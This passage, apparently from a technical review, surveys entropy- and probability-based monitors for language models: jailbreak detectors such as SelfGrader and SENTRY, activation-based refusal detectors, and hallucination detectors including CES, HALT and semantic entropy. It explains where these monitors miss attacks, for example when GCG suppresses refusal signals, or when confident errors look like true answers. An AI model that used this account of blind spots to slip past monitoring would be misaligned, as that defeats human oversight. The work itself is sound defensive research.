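Another way to avoid the problem of direction is to give the first token a fixed meaning. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SelfGrader*, ask a model to grade how malicious a prompt is from 0 to 9, with examples of each level. They read the probabilities of the ten digits and compute the average grade, $s^{+}$. A second request asks how benign the prompt is and gives $s^{-}$. The final score is

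$$s = \tfrac{1}{2}s^{+} + \tfrac{1}{2}(9-s^{-})$$

If the model splits its probability evenly between 7 and 9 on the first question, $s^{+}$ is 8. If $s^{-}$ is 3, the final score is 7. Uncertainty between two high grades still gives a high score, whereas a detector based on confidence would treat that uncertainty as a separate warning sign. This method requires two additional requests to a model, and the score now depends on the model's judgement of the prompt.

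### Weighting tokens by relevance

*Detection of Adversarial Prompts with Model Predictive Entropy* (Rubenbauer, Steindl and colleagues, 2026) presents SENTRY, a detector that gives more weight to tokens that matter more to the meaning of a reply. SENTRY uses TokenSAR, a score that other researchers developed for detecting hallucinations.

SENTRY generates ten tokens, always choosing the most likely one. It then removes each token in turn and measures how much the meaning of the sentence changes, using a program that represents words as vectors. If $r_i$ is the change from removing token $i$ and $s_i$ is that token's surprisal, the score is

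$$\text{TokenSAR} = \sum_i \frac{r_i}{\sum_j r_j}\,s_i$$

The paper calls this an entropy, but the formula uses the surprisal of the chosen tokens. For example, suppose the words in the reply "The capital is Canberra" have surprisals of 0.10, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.36 nats and relevance weights of 0.05, 0.20, 0.05 and 0.70. The plain average is 0.15 nats, but TokenSAR is 0.28 because "Canberra" has most of the weight.

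If the reply contains a refusal phrase, SENTRY counts the attack as failed. Otherwise, SENTRY raises an alarm if the score exceeds the 75th percentile of scores for harmless prompts. Setting this threshold requires no examples of attacks, but about a quarter of harmless prompts will score above it by design.

Rubenbauer and colleagues tested 50 harmless prompts, 50 plain harmful requests and 50 jailbreaks on each model. The scores below are averages of the middle half of each group.

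| Model | Harmless | Plain harmful | Jailbreak | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.44 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.70 | 0.33 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.68 |

Vicuna is again an exception, with jailbreaks scoring slightly lower than harmless prompts. Jailbreaks also scored lower on Falcon3-7B, at 0.09 against 0.21 for harmless prompts, but for a different reason. None of them worked, and the model refused with confidence. Weighting by relevance doesn't always help. Compared with plain average surprisal, it raised F1 from 0.69 to 0.84 on Llama 3, made no difference on Llama 2, and lowered F1 from 0.67 to 0.45 on Vicuna.

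SENTRY also beat Llama Guard 3-1B, a small safety classifier, on most models. But Llama Guard was given only the same ten output tokens as SENTRY, often too little text to contain anything harmful. The team also tested a narrow range of attacks, using one combination of disguises for most models. The results therefore don't establish that SENTRY can detect every kind of attack, although it needs no attack examples.

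### Models that reason before answering

The DeepSeek model in the table writes out its reasoning before it answers, so its first ten tokens are probably the start of that reasoning, which makes the result hard to interpret. At least half of its jailbreak scores rounded to 0.81, which suggests that many replies opened with the same words. The detector may have picked up the jailbreaks' shared format and little about whether the model would comply.

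The recall of 0.68 is also lower than the jailbreak scores imply, since at least three quarters of them were far above the threshold of 0.16. This is probably because the recall also counts plain harmful requests that the model seemed to answer. The keyword search found no refusal in 94% of the responses to plain harmful requests, and their scores were close to those of harmless prompts. An uncertainty detector would miss such responses if the model complied without hesitation. But the keyword search covered only ten tokens, so it would miss a refusal that followed a long stretch of reasoning, and the model may have refused more often than the 94% suggests.

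The other first-token results come mostly from models released in 2023 and 2024. Chen, Xia and colleagues tested FJD on Llama 2, Vicuna and Guanaco, and checked attacks transferred to Llama 3 and ChatGPT-3.5, with AUROCs from 0.88 to 0.96. The newest model Candogan and colleagues tested is GPT-4o-mini. None of the three detectors has results on a leading model from 2026. For a reasoning model, an operator would probably need to test several positions, including the start of the final answer and any point in the reasoning that determines whether the model complies.

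### Signals in earlier layers

A model's output probabilities may omit information available earlier in the network. Candogan and colleagues trained their Vicuna classifier on values from the last hidden layer, just before the model computes its logits. The false positive rate fell from about 12% to at most 0.25%, with equal or better recall on three of the four attacks.

Nikolenko and colleagues, whose study of entropy along the prompt is described in the previous section, compared eight layers in each of three models. One of their measures, Kendall's $\tau$, compares entropy at every pair of positions in the prompt. It is 1 if entropy always rises from one token to the next and −1 if it always falls. The table gives the average AUROC for distinguishing harmful from ordinary prompts, using whichever direction was typical of harmful prompts for each model.

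| Model | Layer about 69% of the way through | Last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Gemma-7B | 0.80 | 0.46 |

The middle layer has a large advantage for Gemma and a negligible one for Qwen. The advantage also applies only to trends, since average entropy was most informative at the last layer. The team picked the 69% layer because it did best on average across the models, so the comparison is slightly biased in its favour.

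These results concern the prompt, so they don't show that a middle layer would improve detection from the first tokens of the reply. Nikolenko and colleagues also didn't check whether the harmful prompts led to harmful answers, and left thinking models to future work. The Llama and Gemma models were base versions, so safety training can't explain the trends in those models.

More direct evidence about refusals comes from *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which traced refusals to the internal activations that cause them. A pattern in earlier layers often persisted even when an attack such as GCG suppressed the refusal signal at the end of the network. A detector based on these activations improved detection of several kinds of attack on Qwen, Llama and Mistral models. Only someone running the model can use such a detector, because commercial interfaces don't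 return internal activations.

Setting a threshold is still a problem for detectors with access to a model's internal layers. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani et al., 2026) tested four detectors that use a model's internal signals, including GradSafe, on four models. It set thresholds to flag 5% of a curated set of harmless instructions, then applied them to prompts from real users. One detector, which compares a prompt's path through the layers with those of known examples, flagged 12% to 27% of the harmless prompts from real users, depending on the model.

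Setting the thresholds on real traffic controlled false positives better, but it also showed that the detectors missed most attacks of some kinds despite a high AUROC. Tehabsim and colleagues therefore recommend reporting recall separately for each kind of attack at a fixed, low false positive rate. None of the first-token studies reports recall this way on real traffic.

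## Detecting hallucinations from token entropy, and the confident errors this misses

A refusal usually shows in the first few tokens of a reply, but a false statement can come anywhere, so most hallucination detectors use the entropy of every token in an answer. They can catch an error when the model's probabilities are spread out at the fact it gets wrong, but some false answers have probabilities as concentrated as those of true ones.

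### Why entropy rises

Training adjusts a language model's weights to lower its average surprisal on text. If the model hasn't learned a fact, putting nearly all the probability on one guess raises that average, because the surprisal is very high whenever the guess is wrong. Suppose a model has never learned the capitals of a group of countries, and the capital is the largest city in 60% of them and the second largest in the rest. The model minimizes its average surprisal by giving the two cities probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40, an entropy of 0.67 nats. A model that has learned the capitals can put nearly all the probability on the right city, so its entropy is close to zero.

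Having several ways to word an answer spreads probability for the same reason. "Canberra", "The capital is Canberra" and "It's Canberra" are all correct. If they are equally likely, the first token has an entropy of 1.10 nats, more than the missing fact produced. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026), a survey of uncertainty measures, gives an example in which a small Qwen model spread its token probabilities over many phrasings of an opinion, although the sampled answers all took the same stance. Moslonka and colleagues, whose token-level score appeared in the first section, found that wording caused false alarms, especially near the start of an answer.

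In theory, an operator could separate missing knowledge from other uncertainty by training many versions of the model. If $\theta$ stands for the weights of one version, the entropy of their averaged predictions has two parts:

$$H(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[H(y \mid x, \theta)\big] + I(y; \theta \mid x)$$

The first part is the average of the versions' entropies, and the second measures how much their predictions differ. If every version splits its probability evenly between "Canberra" and "It's Canberra", the total is 0.69 nats, all from the first part. If half the versions put all their probability on "Canberra" and the other half put all of theirs on "Sydney", the total is again 0.69 nats, but all of it comes from the second part.

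Training many versions of a large model is too expensive, so an operator normally has only one. In the second case, that version could be certain of Sydney and still have an entropy of zero. *Mixture-of-Expert Blocks Contain Strong Hallucination Detection Signals* (2026) looks for a substitute for the disagreement term that needs less computation, using models made of many specialised subnetworks, called experts.

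### The entropy production rate

The simplest detector averages token entropy over the answer. Moslonka and colleagues call this average the entropy production rate (EPR). On trivia questions from TriviaQA, EPR distinguished hallucinated from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.81 across four models with 8 to 24 billion parameters. They calculated it from 15 logprobs per token.

An average can hide one very uncertain token, so the team also trained a weighted version, WEPR. It starts from the contribution of the $k$-th likeliest token at position $j$, which is $s_{k,j} = -p\log_2 p$. (With the probabilities from the first section, Canberra contributes 0.36 bits and Sydney 0.50, so the runner-up matters more than the favourite.) For an answer of $n$ tokens, the score is

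$$\text{WEPR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\Big(\beta_0 + \sum_k \beta_k\, s_{k,j}\Big) + \sum_k \gamma_k \max_j s_{k,j}$$

The second sum takes the largest contribution at each rank, so a single spike still counts in a long answer. Logistic regression fits the weights $\beta$ and $\gamma$ to labelled examples.

WEPR raised the AUROC to between 0.82 and 0.86 on TriviaQA, but the same weights reached only 0.65 to 0.73 on WebQuestions, another set of factual questions. The weights did better at detecting missing context. When the team asked 50 questions about a company's annual report, with and without the relevant pages, WEPR distinguished the two conditions with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.94. That is useful for a service that looks up documents before answering, though this test doesn't measure how many answers were false.

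### The Calibrated Entropy Score

WEPR needs labelled examples of both correct and hallucinated answers. The Calibrated Entropy Score (CES), which Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) proposed in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, needs only a baseline of faithful ones:

1. Collect answers during validation, and have a person or another model remove the hallucinated ones.
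2. Pool the entropies of all the tokens in the remaining answers.
3. For any value $z$, let $F(z)$ be the share of these entropies that are at most $z$.
4. For a new answer with mean entropy $\bar h$ and maximum entropy $h_{\max}$, compute

$$\text{CES} = \sqrt{F(\bar h)\, F(h_{\max})}$$

Suppose the pool contains ten entropies: 0.00, 0.01, 0.02, 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.50, 0.90 and 1.40 nats. The table shows scores for three answers of four tokens each.

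| Answer | Token entropies | Mean, $F$ | Maximum, $F$ | CES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact and wording both clear | 0.02, 0.06, 0.15, 0.01 | 0.06, 0.4 | 0.15, 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Canberra or Sydney? | 0.02, 0.05, 0.02, 0.75 | 0.21, 0.6 | 0.75, 0.8 | 0.69 |
| Canberra for certain, but three ways to begin | 1.10, 0.02, 0.01, 0.03 | 0.29, 0.6 | 1.10, 0.9 | 0.73 |

CES correctly scores the second answer higher than the first. But the third answer scores highest, although the model isn't uncertain about the capital. CES puts entropies on a common scale, which makes scores easier to compare between models, but it doesn't distinguish between causes of high entropy.

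The maximum also becomes less informative as answers get longer, because $F$ describes the entropies of single tokens. If entropies were independent, a faithful answer of 100 tokens would have a 63% chance of containing at least one token above the 99th percentile of the pool. $F(h_{\max})$ is therefore close to 1 for both true and false long answers, so CES ranks them almost entirely by mean entropy.

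Villani and colleagues prove that error rates fall exponentially with output length if token entropies are independent and are higher on average in hallucinations. This guarantee is weak at ordinary lengths. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a threshold 0.1 nats above the mean entropy of faithful outputs, their formula guarantees a false positive rate below 5% only for outputs of almost 20,000 tokens or more. The actual rate may be much lower, but an operator would have to measure it.

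### A small difference in entropy

Villani and colleagues tested ten models on eight sets of questions, with 500 answers for each of the 80 pairs of model and dataset. In 72 pairs, a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test found a significant difference between token entropies in faithful and hallucinated answers. The median distance between the two distributions was only 0.10. At that distance, a threshold on single-token entropy could flag at most ten percentage points more of the tokens in hallucinated answers than of those in faithful ones.

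With so many tokens, even a tiny difference is significant. If answers averaged 50 tokens and 27% of them were hallucinated (the median rate in these tests), a distance of about 0.02 would be significant. The true threshold is higher because tokens in the same answer aren't independent.

The team also subtracted each group's mean and still found a difference in all 80 pairs. They take this as evidence that the distribution's shape matters as well as its average, but the subtraction itself can create such a difference. If most tokens in both groups have an entropy near zero, and the group means are 0.20 and 0.25, subtracting the means moves one cluster to about −0.20 and the other to about −0.25, so the test registers a large gap between two clusters that originally coincided.

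Combining many tokens gives a usable but modest signal. The table shows AUROCs for two of the models. For CES, it uses the version that skips the labelling and pools all answers. Semantic entropy, discussed below, compares the meanings of several sampled answers.

| Questions | Llama-3-8B: CES | Perplexity | Semantic entropy | GPT-4o-mini: CES | Perplexity | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
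| Google searches (NQ-Open) | 0.568 | 0.574 | 0.544 | 0.700 | 0.696 | 0.645 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 0.719 | 0.727 | 0.703 | 0.636 | 0.622 | 0.555 |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 0.685 | 0.668 | 0.525 | 0.669 | 0.682 | 0.536 |
| Simple word problems (SVAMP) | 0.792 | 0.781 | 0.767 | 0.692 | 0.694 | 0.560 |
| Average of all eight datasets | 0.665 | 0.660 | 0.637 | 0.678 | 0.674 | 0.578 |

On average, CES's AUROC is about 0.005 higher than perplexity's, while the standard deviations of the individual AUROCs are between 0.02 and 0.07. CES beat every other method that needs only one answer and no further queries in 43 of the 80 pairs. An operator who already records perplexity would gain little by switching to CES.

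Villani and colleagues used the same 500 answers to build $F$ and to measure the AUROC. This probably inflates the results only slightly, since $F$ just rescales the entropies, and the version without labels did as well as the one with them. But they also compared 44 ways of summarising the entropies on the same answers and chose the formula that ranked first, so some of its small lead may be luck. They didn't test on held-out answers, so we also don't know whether a threshold set on one batch keeps its false positive rate on the next.

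### Log probabilities as a time series

Mean and maximum entropy both ignore token order. If an answer's entropy jumps at a name and stays high afterwards, shuffling the values would leave both measures unchanged. *HALT* (Shapiro, Taneja and Goel, 2026) keeps the order by treating the top 20 logprobs at each token as one step in a time series.

HALT adds five measurements per token to the logprobs, such as the chosen token's rank and the entropy of the alternatives to it. A small recurrent network reads these values token by token, both forwards and backwards, keeping a running summary in each direction. It averages its output over the 15% of positions where its internal signal is strongest and returns a probability that the answer is hallucinated. Because the network also reads backwards, it can't score an answer until the answer is complete. A version that reads only forwards did somewhat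 worse.

The team trained HALT on about 60,000 labelled responses and tested it on ten kinds of task. HALT reached a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for hallucinated and faithful responses) of 0.67, while the best model trained on summary statistics of the same logprobs reached 0.43. A text classifier trained on the same responses scored 0.62, so HALT's advantage doesn't come from the training data alone. Response length also explains little of the advantage, since length alone had an AUROC of 0.56, compared with 0.72 for HALT.

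In these tests, Llama 3.1-8B was a reference model that scored responses written by other models or people. When Llama wrote the answers itself, HALT's AUROC was 0.90 on SQuAD (questions about Wikipedia passages), 0.65 on CoQA (conversations about a text) and 0.59 on XSUM (news summaries).

HALT also has to be trained separately for each model. The detector for Llama scored 0.67 on Llama's logprobs but 0.54 on those from Qwen 2.5, barely above the 0.51 from guessing at random in the right proportions. An operator who replaces the model would need to retrain the detector.

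### Comparing meanings instead of words

Semantic entropy tackles the wording problem directly. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced it in 2023. The operator asks the model the same question several times, groups the answers by meaning, and computes the entropy over the groups:

$$H_{\text{sem}} = -\sum_c p(c)\ln p(c)$$

Here $p(c)$ is the probability of group $c$, which the operator can estimate from the answers' probabilities or from the share of answers in the group. A second model places two answers in the same group if each implies the other. If ten answers all name Canberra in different words, they form one group and the semantic entropy is zero. If seven name Canberra and three name Sydney, it is 0.61 nats.

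This method requires generating nine extra answers and running up to 90 checks of whether one answer implies another. Moslonka and colleagues report that their score takes about 80 microseconds to compute once the logprobs are available, while SelfCheckGPT, another method that compares ten samples, takes at least ten seconds.

The extra computation that semantic entropy requires doesn't reliably improve detection. In the table above, it averaged 0.03 below CES on Llama-3-8B and 0.10 below it on GPT-4o-mini. Its results also depend on the program that groups the answers. If that program treats "Canberra" and "Canberra, in the Australian Capital Territory" as different answers, differences in wording would again raise the entropy.

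Semantic entropy also misses a mistake that the model makes every time. Liang and colleagues show this with a maths question for which the sampled answers agreed on a wrong result. All the answers fall into one group, so the semantic entropy is as low as it would be if they were all correct.

### Errors made with high certainty

A model can be confidently wrong because it learned something false. Two 2025 studies examine a stranger case, in which a model confidently gives a wrong answer to a question it can answer correctly.

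*Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) and *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) first test what the model knows. They ask the model each question six times, once choosing the most likely token at every step and five times sampling at a temperature of 0.5. The model counts as knowing the answer if all six responses match the reference answer. In *HACK*, this was true of about 66% of the TriviaQA questions and 32% of those from Natural Questions, a collection of Google searches. Few questions received between one and five correct answers.

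The researchers then ask the known questions again with a different introduction. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, one introduction sounds like a child asking for help with a school project, and another describes two students taking a hard test and contains deliberate spelling mistakes. *HACK* adds ordinary instructions, including requests for accuracy. After one such request, Llama-3.1-8B changed its answer for Greenland's national animal from the polar bear to the Arctic fox. Between 4% and 14% of the answers to the known questions became wrong, depending on the model, dataset and introduction.

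*HACK* uses steering to test whether the model knew the answers it got wrong. Steering adds a vector to the model's internal activations to push its output towards true answers. It adds no facts, so it should mostly help where the model already has them. It corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on known questions and 5% to 7% of the errors on unknown ones. This supports the distinction between the two groups, but steering left most errors on known questions uncorrected, so it doesn't prove that the model had the fact in each case.

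To measure certainty, both studies use the probability of the first answer token, the gap between that probability and the second most likely token's, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they set the threshold that misclassifies the fewest answers, counting certain errors and uncertain correct answers equally. The share of errors on known questions that were classed as certain was 9% to 43% in *HACK* and 10% to 40% in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*. Semantic entropy also missed some of these errors. For the instruction-tuned Mistral model in *HACK*, it classed 23% of errors on known questions as certain on TriviaQA and 31% on Natural Questions.

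These percentages exclude errors on questions the model can't answer, so they aren't the share of all hallucinations that are confident. Some of the excluded errors are confident too. The percentages also depend on the threshold for certainty. A stricter threshold would lower them, but it would also class more correct answers as uncertain.

Some confident errors recur when the prompt's introduction changes, so they aren't just noise around the threshold. For Llama on Natural Questions, the sets of confident errors under two different introductions overlapped by 26% on average, compared with 5% for random sets of errors of the same size. Confident errors also persisted in a larger model. Certainty in wrong answers was at least as high for the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 as for the 9-billion one.

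### A limit on every entropy test

The model from the first section, which has learned the wrong capital for Australia, gives Sydney a probability of 0.98. Suppose it also gives Paris 0.98 as the capital of France, and spreads the remaining 0.02 in the same way in both cases. Any score computed from the entropies is then the same for both answers, so any threshold flags both or neither.

The same holds for groups of answers. If the entropies of some errors have the same distribution as those of true answers, every threshold flags the same share of both groups. Recall then equals the false positive rate, and the AUROC is 0.5. Villani and colleagues acknowledge this limit for their own test and give the example of a model trained on incorrect data. HALT could still separate the two groups, but only if the order of the entropies or the individual logprobs differed.

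This limits how well a detector can do. Suppose, for illustration, that 30% of a model's hallucinations are indistinguishable from true answers in this way. Even if the detector separates the other 70% perfectly, its AUROC can't exceed 0.85, and its recall at a 5% false positive rate can't exceed 71.5%. More data or a better formula won't raise these limits. To detect the remaining hallucinations, a monitor needs other information, such as a source document, a reference model that has learned the right answer, or the model's internal activations.

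### Training after pretraining makes models more certain

A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so that answers with a probability of 0.7 are correct 70% of the time. Learning to predict text encourages good calibration, as the example of the unknown capitals shows, but later training to follow instructions can undo it.

In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi and colleagues found that about 20% of the base Mistral-7B model's errors on known questions had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, while in the instruction-tuned version about 20% had a probability of at least 0.9. They found similar results for Llama and Gemma, and note that OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 had already described poorer calibration after such training.

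One likely reason is that later training often rewards good answers instead of accurate probabilities. Suppose a model gives Canberra a probability of 0.70 and Sydney 0.25, and these match the real chance that each is correct. If it draws its answer from these probabilities, it is right about 55% of the time (0.70² + 0.25²). If it always writes "Canberra", it is right 70% of the time. Training on correctness therefore pushes the probability of Canberra towards 1, even if the model learns nothing new about Australia's capital.

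An operator therefore can't rely on a threshold set before such training. A cut-off of 0.5 that catches most of the base model's errors would miss many more errors after training. A new threshold can restore some of the detector's accuracy if correct answers have also become more certain.

### Looking inside the model

As with jailbreaks, a model's internal activations can contain signals that are missing from its output probabilities, but only someone who runs the model can read them. In the maths example from Liang and colleagues, the sampled answers agreed on a wrong result, but the model's internal state was close to a direction associated with uncertainty.

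*HALLUSHIFT* (Dasgupta, Nath and colleagues, 2025) combines both kinds of signal. It measures how much each token's representation changes between layers two steps apart, and averages the changes over the answer. The "shift" in its name is this change between layers, not drift over time. It adds features of the token probabilities, such as the lowest probability that the most likely token has at any position, and trains a small neural network on labelled answers.

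On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite popular misconceptions, HalluShift had an AUROC of 0.90 with Llama-2-7B, compared with 0.57 for perplexity. The internal features alone reached 0.85. Many confident errors could explain this pattern, but HalluShift was also trained on labelled answers from the same dataset, while perplexity used no labels.

*HACK* tests internal signals on confident errors. Simhi and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that take one layer's activations as input, to decide when the model should decline to answer. Methods based on certainty did well on errors in general but much worse on confident ones, while the probes did almost equally well on both. Training the probes on more examples of confident errors improved them by a further 1% to 5%.

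### Labels and answer length can distort the results

To compute an AUROC, researchers first have to label each answer as correct or hallucinated. Many studies use ROUGE-L, which scores an answer by the longest sequence of words it shares with a reference answer, and label anything below 0.3 as a hallucination. The score penalises extra words. If the reference is "Canberra" and the model writes "The capital of Australia is Canberra", only one of the six words matches, so the correct answer scores 0.29 and is labelled a hallucination.

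*The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025) compared these labels with human judgements of 200 answers. Only 40% of the answers that ROUGE marked as hallucinated were wrong, compared with 74% of those that GPT-4o-mini marked. The sample was chosen to include many answers on which the two methods disagreed, so ROUGE's error rate on ordinary answers is probably lower.

The researchers then evaluated several detectors with both kinds of label. The table gives average AUROCs over three datasets. EigenScore measures how much the model's internal representations vary between sampled answers.

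| Method | Llama-3.1-8B, ROUGE | Llama-3.1-8B, judge | Mistral-7B, ROUGE | Mistral-7B, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
| EigenScore | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |

AUROC fell most for perplexity on Mistral's answers to Google searches, from 0.852 to 0.584. This is a fall of 31%. Janiak and colleagues report 45.9% because they divide by the lower number. Perplexity held up on Llama, so ROUGE doesn't inflate every result. Semantic entropy was the best of the three methods with the judge's labels. It was not the best in the tests by Villani and colleagues, who also used a language model as judge, so its advantage over methods that need less compute seems to depend on the models and questions.

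Part of the inflation comes from length. No answer longer than 100 tokens reached the ROUGE threshold, whether it was correct or not, so a detector could score well just by flagging long answers. EigenScore correlated with answer length at 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral. When Janiak and colleagues duplicated sentences in Mistral's answers, the AUROC on one dataset rose from 0.85 to 0.96, even though the facts stayed the same.

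Length is also a useful signal, because false answers tended to be longer even with the judge's labels. With five example answers in the prompt, the average length of ten sampled answers had an AUROC of 0.72 for Llama and 0.71 for Mistral, compared with 0.77 and 0.73 for semantic entropy. A new detector should therefore have to beat answer length, as HALT did. HalluShift's high scores need a similar check, because its labels come from BLEURT, an automatic measure of similarity to a reference answer.

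### Long answers and reasoning models

Most of these results come from short answers to factual questions. In a long report, one false figure barely affects the mean entropy, and the token with the highest entropy may just reflect a harmless choice of words.

*IUQ* (2026) reports that methods based on token probability become less effective as answers get longer. It therefore extracts individual claims from a long answer, obtains short answers to questions about each claim, and computes the entropy of those short answers. Because each claim gets its own score, the method can flag particular statements, but every question requires further calls to a model.

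The closest evidence on reasoning errors comes from HALT. Although it was trained without reasoning tasks, it reached a macro-F1 of 0.73 on mathematics and 0.77 on algorithmic problems such as counting objects, compared with 0.44 and 0.24 for perplexity. On code, HALT scored only 0.48, below the 0.67 achieved by the average entropy of the alternatives to the chosen token. Shapiro and colleagues included the same kinds of reasoning tasks, from different datasets, when choosing HALT's settings, so the tasks weren't entirely unseen.

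The responses in that test were existing texts. None of these studies reports separate results for models that write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. Such a model may write Sydney in its reasoning and then change it to Canberra, so high entropy in the reasoning can precede a correct answer. An operator would need to validate separate thresholds for the reasoning and the answer.

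## Why an improbable output is not necessarily a dangerous one

Harmless outputs that look improbable are far more common than confident errors, which are harmful outputs that look probable. This is because almost every long response is extremely improbable and most responses are harmless. Low probability under a safe baseline is therefore weak evidence of danger by itself. An operator also needs to know how probable the same text would be if it came from a harmful source.

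### Some improbable event has to occur

Graliński, Staruch and Jurkiewicz (2024) argue in *Oddballness* that low probability alone doesn't make an event strange. Their example is a bridge deal, which divides 52 cards among four players. There are about 5.36 × 10²⁸ possible deals, so any particular one is extremely unlikely, yet every game begins with one. Individual responses from a language model are also very unlikely. A 300-token response with a mean surprisal of 0.3 nats per token has a probability of $e^{-90}$, or about $10^{-39}$, which is lower than that of any bridge deal.

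Perplexity removes the effect of length by averaging over tokens, but an ordinary token can still have a low probability. After "I was born in", a good model spreads its probability over thousands of place names, so any one of them is unlikely. In "I was born in New … City", by contrast, almost any word other than "York" would be odd.

Oddballness measures this difference by adding up how much more likely each alternative was than the token that occurred:

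$$\xi(p_i) = \sum_j \max(0,\; p_j - p_i)$$

An outcome with a probability of 0.01 has a surprisal of 4.6 nats, but its oddballness depends on the probabilities of the alternatives. Its oddballness is 0.98 if the only alternative has a probability of 0.99, and 0 if it is one of a hundred equally likely outcomes. In the example from the first section, the oddballness is 0 for Canberra, 0.45 for Sydney, and 0.85 for everything else, treated as one token.

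Graliński and colleagues tested oddballness on grammar mistakes in texts by language learners. It beat plain probability with every model and language they tried, though usually by a small margin. With Mistral 7B, F0.5 (which gives more weight to precision than to recall) rose from 41.9 to 46.6 in Czech and from 31.1 to 32.1 on one set of English texts. Oddballness also makes thresholds easier to choose. On another English dataset, the best probability threshold varied from 0.0001 to 0.014 between models, while the best oddballness threshold stayed between 0.84 and 0.91.

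But oddballness measures only how strange a token is. The most likely token always scores 0, so if the program picks the most likely token at each step, the whole response scores 0, even if it contains instructions for making a weapon.

### The most probable sequence can be abnormal

Suppose a coin lands heads 90% of the time, and someone tosses it 100 times. The most probable sequence is 100 heads, which is about 3.5 billion times as likely as any particular sequence of 90 heads and 10 tails. But there are about 17 trillion sequences with exactly 90 heads and only one with 100, so exactly 90 heads will come up 13% of the time, and 100 heads about once in 38,000 attempts.

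If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, a sequence of 100 heads has a surprisal of 0.105 nats per toss, which is below the expected surprisal, or entropy, of 0.325. All heads is the most probable sequence, so a monitor that flags only high surprisal cannot flag it without flagging every other sequence too.

The typical set contains the sequences whose surprisal per step is close to the entropy $H$:

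$$\left| -\frac{1}{n}\ln p(x_1,\dots,x_n) - H \right| \le \varepsilon$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.15$ nats, the typical set for this coin consists of all sequences with 4 to 16 tails. The coin produces one of them 97% of the time. As sequences get longer, this probability approaches 100% for any $\varepsilon$ above zero.

A two-sided test flags a sequence if its surprisal is too far from the expected value in either direction. The lower side can catch repetition loops, which have abnormally low surprisal. Validation responses give a better expected value than the entropy does, because at temperatures below 1 a normal response can have a surprisal well below the entropy.

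### Unfamiliar data can look more probable than familiar data

A density model learns from examples how probable each possible input is. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found that using low probability to flag out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, those unlike the examples, can fail completely. They trained a model called Glow on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, then tested it on photographs of house numbers from another collection, SVHN. The house numbers had an average surprisal, which is lower for more probable inputs, of 2.39 bits per colour value, compared with 3.46 for new CIFAR-10 photographs. An image has 3,072 colour values, so the unfamiliar images averaged about 3,300 bits less surprisal each.

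The same effect appeared in two other kinds of model and with several other pairs of image collections. It did not occur in reverse. A model trained on house numbers gave the CIFAR-10 photographs a lower probability, as one would expect.

Suppose a model describes a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. Under that model, tosses of a two-headed coin have a surprisal of 0.105 nats each, less than the average of 0.325 for the coin the model describes. Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, make this argument with normal distributions and conclude that the result isn't a paradox. A different source can produce mainly the values that the first source's model rates as most probable. Images of house numbers seem to be an example, since Nalisnick and colleagues found that they have roughly the same average colour values as the CIFAR-10 photographs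 but vary less.

Text can show the same reversal. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, treated posts from online discussion groups as familiar and sentences from film reviews as unfamiliar. Flagging low-probability texts as unfamiliar had an AUROC of 0.008, meaning the film reviews almost always had the higher probability. The researchers attribute this to the posts being much longer, since every extra token lowers the probability of the whole text.

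Dividing by length would remove that cause, so this is weaker evidence than the image results, which compared images of the same size. But perplexity does divide by length, and the enciphered jailbreaks described earlier still had lower perplexity than harmless prompts.

### Testing for typicality

A two-sided test can detect some of the cases that a one-sided test gets backwards. In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) measured how far a batch's mean surprisal was above or below that of the training data. They set the threshold by repeatedly drawing batches from validation data.

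With the CIFAR-10 model and a false positive rate of about 1%, the test flagged 42% of batches of two house-number images and every batch of ten. It is therefore better suited to detecting a change across a service than to judging a single response. The test also failed on some pairs of datasets, whatever the batch size. For example, with a model trained on celebrity faces, the surprisals of the faces and the CIFAR-10 photographs overlapped too closely for the test to separate them.

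Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, object that the typical set is an arbitrary choice. If we remove one sequence with 10 tails from the coin's typical set and add the sequence of 100 heads, the new set is the same size and has a higher total probability. (Their example uses a 75% coin, but the argument is the same.) A small set that contains nearly all the probability could therefore just as well include 100 heads. Any reason to suspect 100 heads has to come from outside the model, such as knowing that two-headed coins exist.

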